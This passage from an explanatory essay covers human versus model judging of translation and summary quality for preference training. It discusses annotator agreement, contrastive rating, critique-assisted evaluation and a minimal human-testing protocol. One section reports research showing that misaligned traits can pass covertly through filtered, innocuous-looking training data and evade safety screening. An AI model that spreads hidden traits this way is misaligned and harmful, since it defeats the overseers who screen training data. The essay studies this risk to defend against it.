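| Icelandic | 0.69 | 87.5 and 10.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 94.9 and 1.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 78.5 and 0.9 |

A correlation depends on how much the translations differ and how carefully people rate them. In Egyptian Arabic, the wrong dialect made the differences obvious. When all the translations are about equally good, as in Chinese, or equally bad, as in Maasai, raters' differences in taste and attention affect the correlation more. But Ukrainian had a narrow range of scores and still reached 0.64, so the raters must also have played a part. Only two people rated Ukrainian, compared with 39 for Chinese.

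A rough calculation shows what this means for preference labels. Assume that each score is the true quality plus a random error, that both follow bell curves, and that annotators' errors are independent. If the correlation between two annotators is $\rho$, the chance that one of them puts a random pair in the right order is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{\pi}.$$

By this estimate, an annotator would pick the better candidate about 94% of the time for Egyptian Arabic and 66% for Chinese. Two Chinese annotators would choose the same winner only about 57% of the time. If the candidates came from a single model and their true quality varied half as much, each annotator would be right about 58% of the time.

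At 66%, about a third of the labels are wrong and cancel out half of the right ones, so the average signal is about a third as strong as with perfect labels. At 58%, it is about a sixth as strong. Training can still work if the mistakes are random, as the RLAIF experiment suggests. But some disagreement isn't a mistake, because readers can reasonably want different things.

Low agreement also doesn't mean that the remaining errors are too subtle for people to find. In the Serbian ratings, Kocmi and colleagues found that the official annotators had overlooked some non-existent words in the translations. A translation researcher who re-annotated 40 of the documents also gave some systems very different scores from the official ones.

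| | Official annotators | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| Human translation | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 |

One person's scores can't establish the correct ranking, and this rater may have been unusually strict with some systems. But an invented word is an error regardless of taste, so the official annotators could have caught more errors than they did.

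### Rating several translations at once

Contrastive error span annotation, the side-by-side method WMT planned for 2026, is one way to make human ratings more consistent. Zouhar and colleagues tested its two main changes separately. They first changed only the instructions and interface, still showing annotators one translation at a time. They added a fuller tutorial, clear descriptions of the score bands and a scale with steps of five points. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although annotators took slightly longer on each passage.

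In a second experiment with different annotators, the researchers varied the number of translations on the screen. Going from one to three cut the average time per translated passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, probably in part because annotators had to read the source only once. The difference between annotators fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Noticing an error in one translation can help an annotator spot the same error in another, and seeing several versions shows what a good translation could look like.

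These benefits have limits. Annotators became no more consistent with themselves, and adding a fourth translation increased both the time taken and the disagreement between annotators. They also marked fewer errors per passage when they saw three translations (1.5) than when they saw one (1.9). They may have become more tolerant of legitimate differences or read less closely. A translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the same screen, which is too little to affect most comparisons.

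If random errors shrank by the same 15% as the disagreement, a Chinese preference label in the calculation above would be correct about 68% of the time, up only slightly from 66%. The method saves time and makes rankings more reliable, but a single choice between two good translations still isn't trustworthy.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

A rater who can't spot an error unaided may still be able to confirm it. In the hospital example, a model could point out that *nicht unbedingt* means "not necessarily", and the rater could look it up. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this kind of help with summaries at OpenAI (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They trained a model on human-written critiques, then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of one aspect of a longer text. Half the labellers also saw eight of the model's critiques,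 which they could accept, edit or ignore.

Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The summary's author considered 73% of their unaided critiques valid and 71% of their assisted ones, so the improvement didn't come from accepting every complaint.

The model's critiques also changed how people rated its own summaries. Labellers found a flaw in 54% of the summaries when working alone and in 78% when shown critiques, and the average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though some were serious. The critiques mostly concerned missing content, which makes the method promising for long documents, where models tend to leave things out.

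This may not carry over to training, for two reasons. Saunders and colleagues first tried helping people compare answers, as preference labelling requires, and found that task harder to work with. They also found that models could often recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

Assisted judging has since reached translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which an annotator reviews and edits existing error marks, which may come from the same annotator, another person or an automatic system. They argue that evaluation has to improve along with the models, or noise in the ratings will hide real progress.

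Automatic error marks can also mislead whoever uses them. When Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct selected translations, the share of details such as numbers that survived fell from 0.863 to 0.839 when they showed it the metrics' scores, and to 0.834 when they also showed it the suspected errors. The share rose to 0.911 when they used a stricter prompt, which instructed the model to treat the marks as possibly wrong and to change only what it had confirmed against the source. GPT-5.5 isn't a human rater, and the stricter prompt changed other things too, but people could make the same mistake if they trust the marks too readily.

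### What reading the data may not reveal

Checking every translation in a training set would not guarantee that the set is harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

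Harmful traits spread in the same way. A model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. A copy of the original model, trained on the remaining numbers, gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Other models couldn't reliably detect the traits in the data.

The effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the data (the teacher) and the model that learned from it (the student) had different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why. Suppose the two start with the same parameters and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how changes in the parameters affect the outputs on the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a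 student that learns to imitate them moves in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The first small step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about. This argument doesn't apply when the base models differ, because the same parameters then serve different functions.

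In a self-training loop, every version of the model has the same base, which meets the main condition for the effect. But Cloud and colleagues studied imitation, and their result applies only partly to preference pairs. If one model writes both candidates, hidden traces of its traits should appear about equally in winners and losers. DPO learns from the contrast between the two, so these traces should largely cancel out unless the judge's choices correlate with them. In the first round, the teacher and the student are also the same model, so there is no difference to transfer.

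The risk is greater when the winners come from a changed copy of the model and the losers from the original, as in SynPO, or when the training loss includes an imitation term. It could also come from the judge. CREAM grades an answer by how much earlier training has raised its probability. Let $g(y)$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make output $y$ more likely, and let $\Delta$ now be the change from that earlier training. If the change is small, the grade is approximately $g(y)\cdot\Delta$. The winner has the higher grade, so

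$$\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)\cdot\Delta > 0.$$

The first DPO step on such a pair therefore moves the model further in the direction of its earlier change, including any unwanted part of it. CREAM's consistency check can weaken this effect. This argument comes from the formulas rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in practice. A translation model that starts with no harmful traits may have little to pass on.

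Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Developers therefore need to test how the trained model behaves, including on tasks unrelated to translation or summarisation.

### A minimal arrangement of human input

A developer could leave the writing and most of the judging to models and still ask people for four things:

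1. a rubric that sets out what the users want;
2. a small set of fresh labels for testing the judge;
3. a human evaluation on texts that played no part in training;
4. a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop.

The people who will use the output, or someone who represents them, should write the rubric. It should specify the dialect, register and audience, what a summary must include, and which errors make a text unusable. The clearest evidence that a rubric helps comes from the first experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, in which better instructions and a better interface reduced disagreement even though the translations stayed the same. Wording also affects model judges. Yuan and colleagues found that a model's judgments matched people's far more often with one grading prompt than with another.

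Someone still needs to check how software applies a rubric. For example, Kanojia and colleagues' language detector misclassified some correct Indonesian as Malay and penalised good translations.

The fresh labels should cover pairs written by the current model, because a judge that worked on older outputs may fail on newer ones. When Kanojia and colleagues compared metrics on the best translations from 2025, MetricX's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, xCOMET's 0.17 and CometKiwi's 0.07. On the text-only documents they selected in 2026, MetricX's correlation was 0.07. Part of this drop was probably because they used MetricX to select the documents, which leaves less variation in its scores. A developer who chooses winners with a metric would have the same problem.

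A change of subject matter can have a similar effect. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found that on chemical texts, a field new to the metrics, agreement was 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics and 0.96 for people. They recommend comparing a metric's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. This comparison also helps avoid rejecting a judge too quickly. In the Chinese example, a judge that agrees with a single annotator 57% of the time does as well as another annotator would.

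About 300 labelled pairs would be enough to measure a judge's agreement with people to within roughly six percentage points. Labelling them would take one person about nine hours at the speed Zouhar and colleagues recorded for comparing two translations side by side. If a second person labelled some of the same pairs, the agreement between the two people would show how much to expect from the judge. The labels would no longer be a fair test if they were also used for training.

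For the final evaluation, people should compare the new model with the version before training and with a strong alternative, without knowing which is which. Rating three versions of 200 passages would take about nine hours. No automatic score can replace these human ratings when the question is whether the automatic judge is biased. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* leaves it to human ratings to determine whether its judge rewarded polish or closeness to the source. WMT likewise uses human contrastive ratings as the standard for its 2026 metrics task.

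The stopping rule has the least direct support. In maths, Shafayat and colleagues avoided a collapse by stopping when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Translations and summaries have no answer key, so the developer has to use the fresh labels to decide when to stop. It would be reasonable to stop when the judge agrees with people on the newest pairs no more often than chance, or when people no longer prefer the new version to the last one. The developer should keep the final test texts out of these checks, because choosing the version that happens to score best on them would exaggerate the improvement.

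### Are the human labels worth paying for?

Human labels can make training more expensive without improving it. They improved Lee and colleagues' summaries no more than a model's labels did, and they barely improved Xu and colleagues' translations. Lyu and colleagues' error detector did at least as well without human labels.

Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere go further and use a model for evaluation too. In *North Small Translate*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores translations for accuracy and fluency without a reference translation. They argue that metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well, while scores from strong general-purpose models do. A model judge could be more consistent than a tired annotator, and it can work in languages where qualified raters are hard to find.

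These results are a good reason not to buy tens of thousands of human labels for training, but a much weaker reason not to buy a few hundred for testing. Lee and colleagues needed human raters to show that the model's labels were good enough, and Lyu and colleagues needed human annotations to compare their detectors. Cohere's case for model judges rests partly on earlier comparisons with human ratings, and for spoken texts it gave its judge transcripts that people had corrected.

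Averaging over a test set also removes much of the noise. If the averages still don't show which of two versions is better, collecting more ratings would cost money and might only confirm that the difference is too small for users to notice. The developer could then choose the cheaper model, or ask users whether they prefer one style to the other.
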